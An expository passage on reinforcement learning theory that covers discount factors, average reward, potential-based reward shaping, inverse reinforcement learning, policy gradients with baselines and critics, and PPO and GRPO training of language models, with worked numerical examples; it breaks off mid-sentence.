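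Suppose an agent spends one step in state X and then stays in state Y forever, and it can't tell the two apart. Action a gives a reward of 3 in X and 0 in Y, while b gives 0 in X and 1 in Y. With γ = 0.7, the discounted return from the starting state is 3 for "always a" and 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 for "always b". Scoring policies by this return therefore ranks "always a" higher, even though it earns nothing after the first step. This objection to the score is weaker when γ is high, since "always b" has the higher return here for any γ above 0.75. It doesn't apply when the agent starts again from the same states, as a program in a simulator can.

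Others would read 1 − γ as the chance that the process stops after each step, which means the task is not a continuing one. A run then lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. If the process restarts whenever it stops, the long-run reward per step is 1 − γ times the discounted return from the start, so the discounted score is an average reward in a task with random restarts. For "always right" with γ = 0.9, this average is 0.947 per step.

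This is a good defence when the restarts are real, but a data centre doesn't return to its initial state every ten steps. If the true chance of a restart is one in a million per step, γ should be 0.999999, and Naik and colleagues regard tasks with such long episodes as episodic in name only.

The remaining option, which Naik and colleagues allow, is to accept average reward as the goal and use γ only as a parameter of the algorithm. An algorithm that maximised the discounted value averaged over the states it visits would also maximise average reward, whatever γ it used, but common algorithms don't do that. Q-learning acts greedily in each state separately, so with γ = 0.3 it learns to go left in the two-loop task and earns half the reward it could, no matter how much data it has.

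To be safe, such an algorithm needs a γ above the task's threshold, which is unknown. Naik and colleagues add that most algorithms for learning discounted values become increasingly unstable as γ approaches 1, and they take this as a reason to use average reward directly. Someone who has a rough idea of how long actions take to have consequences may still prefer to choose a γ and test it.

### When a lower γ gives a better policy

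Designers often train with a γ lower than their goal implies. In a background chapter of his thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) says that γ should ideally come from the task, but that agents with neural networks are generally much more stable with γ below 1, even if the goal includes no discounting.

Limited data is another reason. Suppose action a pays 1 and leads to state A, while action b pays 0 and leads to state B. The agent then stays in that state forever and receives a random reward with a standard deviation of 1 on every step. It has seen 25 rewards from each state, so its estimate of each state's mean reward has a standard error of 0.2. Computing an action's value multiplies this error by γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 for γ = 0.5 and 99 for γ = 0.99.

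The designer wants the highest return with γ = 0.99, but the agent may plan with a different γ. The table shows how often it chooses the right action if its errors have a normal distribution:

| γ used for planning | A and B have equal means (a is right) | B's mean is 0.1 higher (b is right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.98% | 0.07% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 48% |
| 0.99 | 51% | 62% |

If the two states are equally good, the agent should take the immediate reward of 1. With γ = 0.5 it almost always does, but with γ = 0.99 its estimation errors are so much larger than the reward that its choice is close to random. If B is slightly better, the long-run gain is worth far more than 1, but an agent that plans with γ = 0.5 almost never pursues it. With more data, the estimation errors shrink and the advantage of a low γ disappears.

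Nan Jiang and colleagues gave a general explanation of this effect in 2015, for agents that plan with a model estimated from data. With γ = 0, only immediate rewards matter, so errors in the estimated transitions can't change the policy. As γ rises, more policies can be optimal under some set of transitions, which gives the agent more ways to fit its policy to noise. In 2020, Ron Amit, Ron Meir and Kamil Ciosek showed that for several TD methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a penalty term to the quantity the method minimises. In their experiments, the benefit of lowering γ depended strongly on the data, including how much there was.

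A high γ makes learning difficult partly because an agent whose estimates start at zero has to learn a large constant as well as the small differences between states that matter for choosing actions. With γ = 0.99, the values for "always right" are 99.50 at the top, 98.50 at L and 100.50 at R. Almost all of each value is the constant r(π)/(1 − γ) = 100, which is the same in every state and doesn't affect which action is best. Subtracting it leaves −0.50, −1.50 and 0.50, which are close to the differential values. With γ = 0.999, the constant is 1,000, but the differences between states hardly change.

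In 2024 Naik, Sutton and two co-authors proposed reward centering, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from every reward. This removes the constant that the average reward adds to every state's value, and keeps the discount. They reported that discounted methods performed better with centering in continuing tasks, and that the improvement grew as γ approached 1. Adding the same number to every reward made the ordinary methods much worse but did not affect the centered ones.

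Centering rewards makes a high γ easier to use, but it doesn't change the values of γ at which the optimal policy changes. Subtracting a constant from every reward in an endless task lowers all action values by the same amount, so with γ = 0.3 the agent in the two-loop task still goes left.

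## Which rewards lead to the same behaviour

For a fixed environment and γ, the rewards determine which policies are optimal, but very different rewards can make the same policy optimal. Subtracting a constant from every reward, for example, is one of many changes that do not affect the optimal policy of an endless task. Designers can use this freedom to make a task easier to learn, but it also makes it harder to work out an agent's rewards from its behaviour.

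### Rescaling and shifting

Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every return, and therefore every value, by the same number. A firm that counts its profits in cents instead of dollars has values a hundred times as large and the same optimal policy. (The scale does matter if the agent also receives an entropy bonus, because larger rewards then outweigh the bonus.)

In an endless task, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every return. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, the value of the top state in the two-loop task rises from 5.263 to 15.263 for "always left" and from 9.474 to 19.474 for "always right".

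In an episodic task, the agent collects the constant only until the episode ends, so long episodes gain more than short ones. Suppose a maze has two exits. The near one is three steps away and has a prize of 5, the far one is eight steps away and has a prize of 8, and each step costs 1. Without discounting, the returns are:

| Added to every step | Near exit | Far exit | Never leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
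| 0 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 8 − 8 = 0 | −∞ |
| 0.5 | 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 | 8 − 4 = 4 | −∞ |
| 2 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 8 + 8 = 16 | +∞ |

The far exit is better when the constant exceeds 0.4. When it exceeds 1, each step earns a positive reward and the best policy is never to leave.

### Bonuses for making progress

You can train a dog to fetch slippers by rewarding it first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up (Parr, *Shaping*, 2024). Psychologists call this shaping. Designers add similar bonuses for agents that would rarely reach the real reward by chance, but a fixed bonus can distract an agent from its task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which bonuses leave the optimal policy unchanged.

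In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm were training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in lecture slides by Klassen, 2016). Parr gives the example of a robot footballer that gets a bonus for getting the ball, so it touches the ball over and over and never tries to score.

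Klassen reduces the bicycle problem to a row of positions where each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, and the agent can repeat this forever. If each step back also loses 3, the round trip earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus.

The general rule gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following bonus to the reward for moving from s to s':

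F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, we can add up the discounted bonuses over the first n steps of a run from s:

[γΦ(S₁) − Φ(s)] + γ[γΦ(S₂) − Φ(S₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(Sₙ) − Φ(s)

The potentials of the states in between cancel, as the values did in the proof of the performance difference lemma. With finitely many states and γ below 1, γⁿΦ(Sₙ) goes to zero. So every run from s loses exactly Φ(s), whatever the agent does. For every policy π, the new values are

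v_π(s) − Φ(s) and q_π(s, a) − Φ(s)

The ranking of policies by value therefore stays the same in every state, so optimal policies stay optimal. A policy whose value was within 0.1 of the optimal value also remains within 0.1 of it.

If the task can end, the end state needs a potential of 0. Otherwise the return from a run of n steps includes an extra γⁿΦ(end), which depends on n. This is why adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal policy in the maze. A potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state gives a bonus of exactly c per step, but the exit must have a potential of 0, so the bonus for the last step has to be c/(1 − γ) instead. With γ = 0.9 and c = 2, the agent would need a bonus of 20 for the step into the exit.

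In the two-loop task with γ = 0.9, let R have a potential of 2 and the other states 0:

| State and action | Original reward | Bonus | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| top, left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| L, back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| top, right | 0 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
| R, back | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The right loop now gives its reward one step earlier, discounted by one step. Under "always right", the value of R falls from 10.526 to 8.526 and the value of the top stays at 9.474. An agent that considers only its next reward now goes right too.

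The theorem requires the γ in the bonus to match the agent's γ. With γ = 0.3 in both, the bonus for going right is only 0.6, and the agent still goes left, which is optimal for it. Parr mentions that people sometimes leave γ out of the bonus. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 is next to a goal with a reward of 10, in a state with a potential of 20. With the correct bonus, waiting gives −2 per step, or a discounted total of −20 if the agent waits forever. Taking the last step gives 10 − 20 = −10, which is better. Without γ in the bonus, waiting gives 0, so the agent never takes the last step.

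### The value function as a bonus

Now let the potential be the optimal value function v*. The expected new reward for taking action a in state s is

r(s, a) + γ Σ_s' p(s' | s, a) v*(s') − v*(s) = q*(s, a) − v*(s)

With v* as the potential, an action's expected shaped reward is its advantage under an optimal policy, which is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other. In the two-loop task, going left at the top gives a shaped reward of −0.8 and every other action gives 0. An agent that maximises only its expected next reward is therefore optimal, and in this sense v* is the best potential. The new optimal values are all 0, so value iteration that starts from zeros converges after one sweep, as Parr points out.

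In practice the potential is a rough guess at v*, since a designer who knew v* wouldn't need to train anything. Klassen describes a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction about 80 per cent of the time. An agent ten cells from the goal needs about 10/0.8 = 12.5 steps, so a reasonable potential there is −12.5. Ng, Harada and Russell report that potentials based on distance or subgoals can cut learning time substantially.

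Q-learning with a table can get the same effect without a bonus. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares an agent that receives the bonus with one that doesn't but whose entries start higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, their entries always change by the same amounts. In the two-loop task, the second agent starts with an entry of 2 for R. Its first trip to the right gives a target of 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the first agent gets the same 1.8 from its shaped reward. Within a state, the two agents' entries differ by the same constant for every action, so the agents choose alike if their choices depend only on differences between entries. A bad potential therefore does the same harm as a bad initial guess. It can't change which policy is optimal, but Wiewiora warns that entries that start too low can make the search for a goal exponentially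 long.

Ng, Harada and Russell also prove a converse, that any bonus without the potential form changes the optimal policy for some environments and rewards. This is a worst-case result, so such a bonus can still leave the optimal policy unchanged in a particular task. For example, a bonus of 0.5 for going left in the two-loop task doesn't have the potential form, but right remains optimal with γ = 0.9 because the bonus is smaller than right's original advantage of 0.8.

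### Working back from behaviour to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Oh) derives the condition for rewards that depend only on the current state: the policy's action must lead to next states whose average value is at least as high as for any other action.

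In the two-loop task, the rewards depend on the action too. Let the left loop pay a and then b, and the right loop c and then d. "Always right" is optimal exactly when

c + γd ≥ a + γb

Setting all four rewards to zero satisfies this. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour we might observe. Another solution has a penalty of 5 on the way back from L, a penalty of 1 on the way back from R, and no other rewards. An agent with these rewards goes right because the penalty there is smaller, so it behaves the same as an agent with the original rewards. If we then change the environment so that agents can stay at the top for a reward of 0, it stays, while an agent with the original rewards keeps going right.

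An optimal agent shows which action is best but not by how much. An agent with an entropy bonus of weight λ gives more away, because it chooses each action with probability

π(a | s) = exp[(q(s, a) − v(s))/λ]

where q and v include the future bonuses. With the original rewards, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, right is worth 0.8 more than left, so the agent goes right 69 per cent of the time. From that frequency, an observer who knows γ and λ can recover the 0.8. The inequality becomes an equation, but we can still choose three of the four rewards freely.

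Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that this holds in general. For any list of state values v that we care to choose, exactly one set of rewards gives both those values and the observed policy:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s' p(s' | s, a) v(s')

So there is one free number per state. The terms with v are the expected shaping bonus for a potential of −v, so any two sets of rewards that fit the same policy differ only by shaping. Without an entropy bonus, more sets of rewards fit the same policy. For example, raising the reward at R from 2 to 3 keeps "always right" optimal, but no potential produces that change.

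If we choose v = 0 everywhere, the reward is λ log π(a | s), and the agent has no reason to look ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods for inferring rewards implicitly make a similar assumption, and so treat the observed agent as short-sighted.

We can separate immediate rewards from future ones by observing agents that have the same rewards but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues prove that two such agents are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, provided that their decision problems differ enough. The two-loop task is too simple for this. With γ = 0.5, the agent goes left and right equally often, so c + 0.5d = a + 0.5b. Combined with the equation for γ = 0.9, this gives d = b + 2 and c = a − 1. Observing more discount factors adds nothing, because the choice between the loops depends only on the difference between their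 first-step rewards and the difference between their second-step rewards. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked condition that is necessary and sufficient for several agents to determine the rewards up to a constant.

| What we know | What follows for the rewards | Rewards left free |
|---|---|---|
| "Always right" is optimal at γ = 0.9 | c + 0.9d ≥ a + 0.9b | 4, within this limit |
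| Choice frequencies at γ = 0.9 | c + 0.9d = a + 0.9b + 0.8 | 3 |
| Choice frequencies at γ = 0.9 and 0.5 | d = b + 2 and c = a − 1 | 2 |
| Optimal action values at γ = 0.9 | all four rewards | 0 |

The last row follows from the Bellman optimality equation, since each expected reward is the action's value minus the discounted best value that follows.

We don't always need to know the exact rewards. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) propose a test for whether it matters that different rewards could have produced the same data. Data are sufficient for a purpose if any two sets of rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result for that purpose. For example, knowing every optimal policy is sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the same environment, but not for finding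 one after a new action is added. Later computation can't restore information missing from an intermediate result, so if that result is too ambiguous for a purpose, anything computed from it is too.

### Behaviour that no reward produces

A designer works in the opposite direction, from the behaviour to a reward that will produce it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants an agent, Bob, to do. She has to express it as a Markov reward, which can't depend on earlier history. They let her describe the task in three ways:

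- A set of acceptable policies, which must all be optimal from the start state, while every other policy is worse.
- A partial ordering of policies, for instance into great, good and dangerous ones.
- A partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which can include preferences about how and when Bob reaches a goal.

Orderings let Alice rank failures. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" doesn't settle whether walking into a fire is worse than standing still.

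For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues show that some tasks have no suitable reward. Suppose a car alternates between two stretches of road, A and B, and can keep left or right on each. Either side is fine as long as it is the same on both. (Their version asks for a different action in each state, which is the same problem with the labels on one stretch swapped.) Each policy's value is the sum of what it earns on A and what it earns on B:

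| | Left on B | Right on B |
|---|---|---|
| Left on A | left A + left B (acceptable) | left A + right B |
| Right on A | right A + left B | right A + right B (acceptable) |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, so they can't both exceed the other two. If both acceptable policies are optimal, the other two must be optimal as well. This is true for every γ. A larger example is a grid where an agent may choose any direction but must always move in that direction.

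We can count such tasks on the two roads. The four policies form 15 possible sets of acceptable policies. A reward can make exactly the policies in a set optimal only if the set allows left, right or either on each road, independently of the other road, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 sets. If the acceptable policies need not be equally good, only better than all the others, 13 of the 15 sets are possible, all except "same side" and "opposite sides".

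Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward could express. Rewards could again express more sets under the looser requirement, and they could express fewer when the acceptable policies were less alike. Abel and colleagues take this as evidence that such tasks are not contrived exceptions, which seems right. But designers don't pick policies at random, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often they will have a task that no reward can express.

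A policy's value is the sum of the rewards weighted by its discounted visits, so each of Alice's requirements is a linear condition on the rewards. She can therefore use a linear program to find a suitable reward or prove that there is none, in time polynomial in the size of her task description. For a set of acceptable policies, she only has to compare them with policies that differ from one of them in a single state. By the policy improvement theorem, if the acceptable policies outperform all of these, they outperform every other policy.

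In one test, Alice wanted either of two very cautious policies on a slippery grid with a fire. Q-learning quickly found one of them with the reward from the linear program, while the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. But to use the linear program, Alice must already know the environment and list the policies she would accept. As with modal tasks, two environments may each have a suitable reward even though no single reward works in both.

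One of Abel and colleagues' examples requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues compare policies only by the outcomes they produce, so their approach can't express this requirement. The car example is more serious because the outcomes do differ. It violates Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom, since the side the car takes on A determines which side is better on B. If the state includes the last side chosen, a reward for matching it solves the problem. Abel and colleagues don't allow this because they take the states as given.

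Another solution is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some list of rewards can pick out that set. For the car, one reward could measure how much more it keeps left on A than on B, and a second could measure the reverse. Among deterministic policies, only the two acceptable ones keep both totals at or above zero. A car that tosses a coin on each road would also pass this test on average, so the restriction to deterministic policies matters.

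*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares rewards with other ways of stating a goal, including reward machines, which change the rewards according to what has happened so far, and linear temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "always" and "eventually". In a two-state task like the car's, both can express an ordering of policies that no Markov reward can. But Markov rewards can also express an ordering that linear temporal logic can't. If all that matters is whether the agent ever visits a certain state, a Markov reward can rank the policies correctly, but average reward may not, since one-off events don't affect it.

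## Value functions in systems trained today

The agents described so far estimate values and pick the action with the highest one. Large systems today usually represent the policy directly with a neural network and adjust the network's parameters to raise the expected return. Many also train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value function. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to evaluate the policy's actions, and developers can often discard the critic after training.

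### Adjusting the policy directly

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and J(θ) for its expected discounted return from the starting states. The gradient ∇J lists how fast J rises with each parameter, so a small enough step along it improves the policy. In 1999, Richard Sutton and colleagues published the policy gradient theorem, which expresses the gradient in terms of action values:

∇J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) q_π(s, a)

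Here d(s) is the discounted number of visits to state s under the current policy.

We can check this on the two-loop task with γ = 0.9. Suppose the agent goes right at the top with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which rises with θ at the rate p(1 − p). At θ = 0 the agent goes right half the time, and the rate is 0.25. The agent makes 5.263 discounted visits to the top, and going right there is worth 0.8 more than going left, so the gradient is 5.263 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.053. Raising θ by that amount raises p to 0.74 and the expected return from 7.368 to 8.38. The gradient shrinks as p approaches 1, so the policy keeps getting closer to always going right but never reaches it.

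The formula can omit the effect of a policy change on how often each state is visited. By the performance difference lemma, using the old visit frequencies in place of the new ones causes an error proportional to the change in those frequencies multiplied by the change in action probabilities. For a small policy change, both factors are small, so their product is second-order and does not affect the gradient.

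An agent without a model has to estimate the gradient from its own runs. Suppose it takes action Aₜ in state Sₜ and then collects the return Gₜ. That step contributes

γᵗ Gₜ ∇log π(Aₜ | Sₜ)

and the contributions from a run add up to the gradient on average. The logarithm divides the slope of an action's probability by the probability itself, which makes up for the agent taking common actions more often. Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm (1992) works this way.

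### Baselines and critics

These estimates are very noisy. With the fair coin, the first decision at the top should contribute 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 to the gradient. But a run that starts with right contributes 0.5 × 7.768 = 3.884 on average, and a run that starts with left contributes −0.5 × 6.968 = −3.484, so the agent has to average many runs of both kinds to estimate the 0.2.

If the agent subtracts the value of the top, 7.368, from every return, right contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on average and left contributes −0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.2. The mean is the same as before, and the only remaining noise comes from later coin tosses. The standard deviation falls from 3.69 to 0.28, so the agent needs about 180 times fewer runs for the same accuracy.

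The subtracted number is called a baseline. Subtracting it doesn't change the mean because the probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1, so their slopes add up to 0, and subtracting the same number from every action value subtracts that number times 0. This works only if the baseline doesn't depend on the action the agent took. If the baseline were the return itself, for example, the difference would always be 0 and the agent would learn nothing. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes the state value as the standard, near-optimal baseline for reducing variance. Subtracting the state value also turns the return into an estimate of the advantage.

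A critic V supplies that state value. It can replace part of the return too, because the TD error

δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

already estimates the advantage after a single step. Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, combines the two approaches by adding up δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ and so on. With λ = 0 only the first error counts, so there is little noise but any mistake by the critic passes straight into the policy. With λ = 1 the intermediate values cancel and leave Gₜ − V(Sₜ), which has more noise and no bias. If the critic were perfect, every λ would give the right advantage on average, so λ belongs to the estimator, whereas γ changes the goal.

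In robot control, the critic often guides the policy more directly. In *Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization*, Kim, Ki and colleagues (2026) train simulated robots whose actions vary continuously, so the agent can't compare them one by one. Instead, the policy network follows the slope of the critic, a learned action-value function, towards better actions. The stated goal is still to maximize the expected discounted return, with γ below 1.

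### The missing γᵗ

The gradient estimate contains the factor γᵗ because J discounts every reward from the start of the run. A decision at step 100 affects only rewards whose weight in J is γ¹⁰⁰ or less. Most programs leave this factor out. They pool the steps of many runs, draw from the pool at random and count every step equally, although they still use γ to compute the return.

Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, pointed out that several popular methods omit the factor, including some whose designers had claimed unbiased estimates. Without it, late states count as much as early ones. Weighting states this way resembles averaging the discounted values over the states a policy visits, which ranks policies by average reward. Thomas proved that for some continuing tasks these methods follow a version of the gradient of average reward.

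The two-loop task is a counterexample to that. The agent has a choice only at the top, so leaving out γᵗ changes the size of the update but not its direction. With γ = 0.3, the agent still learns to go left, as Q-learning does.

Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the update without γᵗ need not be the gradient of any function. For a smooth function of two parameters, the slope along the first changes with the second at the same rate as the slope along the second changes with the first. In their example, the agent receives a reward of 1 only if it chooses correctly in two successive states, each with its own parameter. Leaving out γᵗ makes one of these rates γ times the other, so the update cannot be the gradient of any function.

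That agent still learns to choose correctly in both states. In another of their examples, the agent learns the worst possible policy. The agent makes two decisions that matter, and a single parameter sets the probability of choosing a in both states:

| | First reward | Second reward | Third reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 1 | −2 | 100 |
| Always b | −1 | 2 | −100 |

When γ is 0, the true gradient depends only on the first decision, where a is better by 2. If the update omits γᵗ, the second decision counts in full, and b is better there by 4 because the agent ignores the third reward. The combined update therefore favours b, and the policy approaches "always b". That policy has a discounted return of −1 and an undiscounted return of −99, whereas "always a" would have earned 1 and 99. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and note that long tasks allow similar examples with γ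 at 0.99 or higher. The example relies on sharing a parameter between states, as every neural network does.

They also examined eight policy-gradient algorithms in a widely used software library. All eight left out the factor, only one of the eight papers pointed this out, and two wrongly presented the result as a gradient. (The theorem doesn't cover all eight complete algorithms, since some reuse old data or add entropy bonuses.)

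The omission seems to do little harm in practice. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that the uncorrected update still leads to the optimal value if each state-action pair has its own parameter and the agent keeps visiting every state. Intuitively, changing the weight on a state doesn't change which of its actions have a positive advantage. They also show that the mismatch disappears as γ approaches 1.

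Wang and colleagues describe experiments from 2022 in which restoring the factor made a program perform worse on some tasks. With γ = 0.99, the correct weighting gives almost no weight to what the agent does after the first few hundred steps, which few designers want. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) therefore treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. This seems the most accurate description of what people use the update for. On this view γ is a setting of the algorithm, as Naik and colleagues recommended for other reasons.

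### A language model's decision problem

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) model this as an MDP in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt. An action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the next state. The episode ends when the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit.

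The Markov property holds because the state contains the whole history. The environment is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the prompt and the policy.

For problems with checkable answers, the reward is usually 0 for every token before the end, then 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Every episode ends, so γ can be 1, and *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) reports that it commonly is. A γ of 0.999 would reduce the reward for a correct answer after 5,000 tokens to 0.007. With γ = 1, the factor γᵗ is always 1, so the problem described in the last section does not arise.

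The value of a partial answer is then the probability that the model will finish it correctly. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24. We can treat each line of the answer as one action and make up some plausible probabilities:

| Line | Chance of a correct answer afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing written yet | 0.60 | |
| 17 × 20 = 340 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 17 × 4 = 58 | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Check: 17 × 4 is 68 | 0.90 | +0.75 |
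| 340 + 68 = 408 | 1.00 | +0.10 |

Only the last line earns a reward, so the advantage of each line is the change in the probability of success. The advantages add up to 0.40, the final reward of 1 minus the initial success probability of 0.60. Training with an accurate critic would therefore discourage the slip on the second line and strongly encourage the check, even though both are part of a successful answer.

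The probabilities depend on the policy as well as the text. After the slip, a model that rarely checks its work might have only a 2 per cent chance of success, while one that always checks might have a 90 per cent chance.

### Replacing the critic with a group

Developers who trained language models on human feedback mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2017. In the procedure outlined in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), people compare several responses to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and PPO trains the language model to raise the predicted score. The value of a partial response is then an expected score instead of a probability.

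PPO uses each batch of responses for several updates, so the policy being trained comes to differ from the one that generated them. It multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and removes the incentive for further change once that ratio has moved far enough from 1, for instance by 20 per cent. The advantages come from a critic. Training this critic takes a lot of memory because, as *CRAFT* (2026) notes, it is about as large as the policy.

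DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, removed the critic in its DeepSeekMath paper of 2024. Its method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, has the model write a group of responses to the same prompt and gives every token in response i the advantage

(Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each token in a correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and each token in a wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the group's rewards provide no training signal.

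The group mean estimates the value of the prompt before the model has written anything. GRPO makes this estimate afresh for each prompt by sampling answers, instead of using a critic network. It doesn't estimate the values of partial answers, so in the multiplication example the slip would get the same positive advantage as the correction.

The objective is still the expected reward, usually minus a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) compares the two methods term by term and finds that only the advantage differs.

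GRPO's group mean includes the response's own reward, which a strict baseline may not include. With eight responses, this only multiplies the average update by 7/8 and leaves its direction unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. If the model solves a prompt with probability P, then with large groups the division multiplies that prompt's gradient by 1/√(P(1 − P)), which turns the gradient of P into the gradient of 2 arcsin √P. Raising one raises the other, so for a single prompt the goal is the same. But when getting better at one prompt means getting worse at another, the division gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

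DeepSeekMath reported that GRPO raised the score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems. In January 2025 the DeepSeek-R1 paper reported a larger gain for a much bigger model trained with rewards from simple automatic checks, from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

### Critics return

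One argument against critics was that they trained badly on long answers. GAE with λ = 0.99 gives the final reward a weight of about 0.00004 at a token 1,000 steps before the end, so the training signal for early tokens comes almost entirely from the critic's own predictions. The survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) describes two remedies from the VC-PPO method, which trains the critic before the policy starts to change and uses separate values of λ for the critic and the policy. Separate values let the critic learn from final rewards while the policy still benefits from less noise.

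In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) combined ideas of this kind into seven additions to PPO. They reported a score of 60.4 on AIME 2024 with the open model Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 50 for DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, on the same model. One of the additions raises λ for longer answers. Qi and colleagues use the formula λ = 1 − 1/(0.4L) for an answer of L tokens, which gives 0.9975 for 1,000 tokens and 0.99975 for 10,000. In both cases the final reward keeps about 8 per cent of its weight at the first token.

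Qi and colleagues looked for the causes of the instability with a simple test. They took 1,460 mathematical problems that a small model could already solve and trained it on those problems alone. A sound method should reach nearly 100 per cent, but ordinary PPO improved at first and then collapsed. They fixed one component at a time, and several of the fixes follow from what a value function is:

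- The value of a partial answer is a probability, so it must lie between 0 and 1. Standard critics can predict anything, and some of their predictions fell well outside that range. Forcing them into it made training more stable.
- When λ is below 1, the critic's training targets contain its own earlier predictions. The critic then seemed to explain its targets almost perfectly while the policy remained unstable. Training it on final rewards removed this illusion.
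- Many programs rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size. But as a policy approaches the optimum, the advantages of the actions it takes should shrink towards zero, so rescaling them turns leftover noise into large updates.

The full method, which uses a critic, learns from one response per prompt. On about 40,000 problems it did better than Dr. GRPO with 16 responses per prompt, and it matched or beat Dr. GRPO across all the reported mathematical tests, with models of up to 30 billion parameters. Both methods used the same total number of responses, so the method with a critic saw 16 times as many different prompts in each round, which may account for part of its lead. That advantage is still fair, because the reason to use a critic is to learn from a single response.

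GRPO and its variants remain the usual choice in published work on reasoning. *CRAFT*, from September 2026, calls GRPO the de facto choice, and *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls it the most popular algorithm for such tasks. The results of Yue and colleagues and of Qi and colleagues suggest that critics fell out of use because of how people trained them. But both teams tested their own methods, on open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

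### Discounting to get shorter answers

With γ = 1, a correct answer has the same return whether it takes 200 tokens or 20,000. Training often makes answers longer, and longer answers take more compute to produce. Ayoub and colleagues therefore reintroduce discounting, with γ slightly below 1.

Suppose a model can answer in two ways. The long way takes 1,000 tokens and is correct 90 per cent of the time, and the short way takes 200 tokens and is correct 85 per cent of the time. The long way is better when

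0.90 × γ¹⁰⁰⁰ > 0.85 × γ²⁰⁰

or γ⁸⁰⁰ > 0.944, which requires γ to be above about 0.99993. The effective horizon is then 14,000 tokens, fourteen times the length of the long answer, and even so the two ways are only tied. With γ = 0.999, which would be a patient setting for many robots, the short way wins by 0.70 to 0.33.

For γ close to 1, Ayoub and colleagues show that the expected return of a policy with success probability P and an average successful length L is approximately

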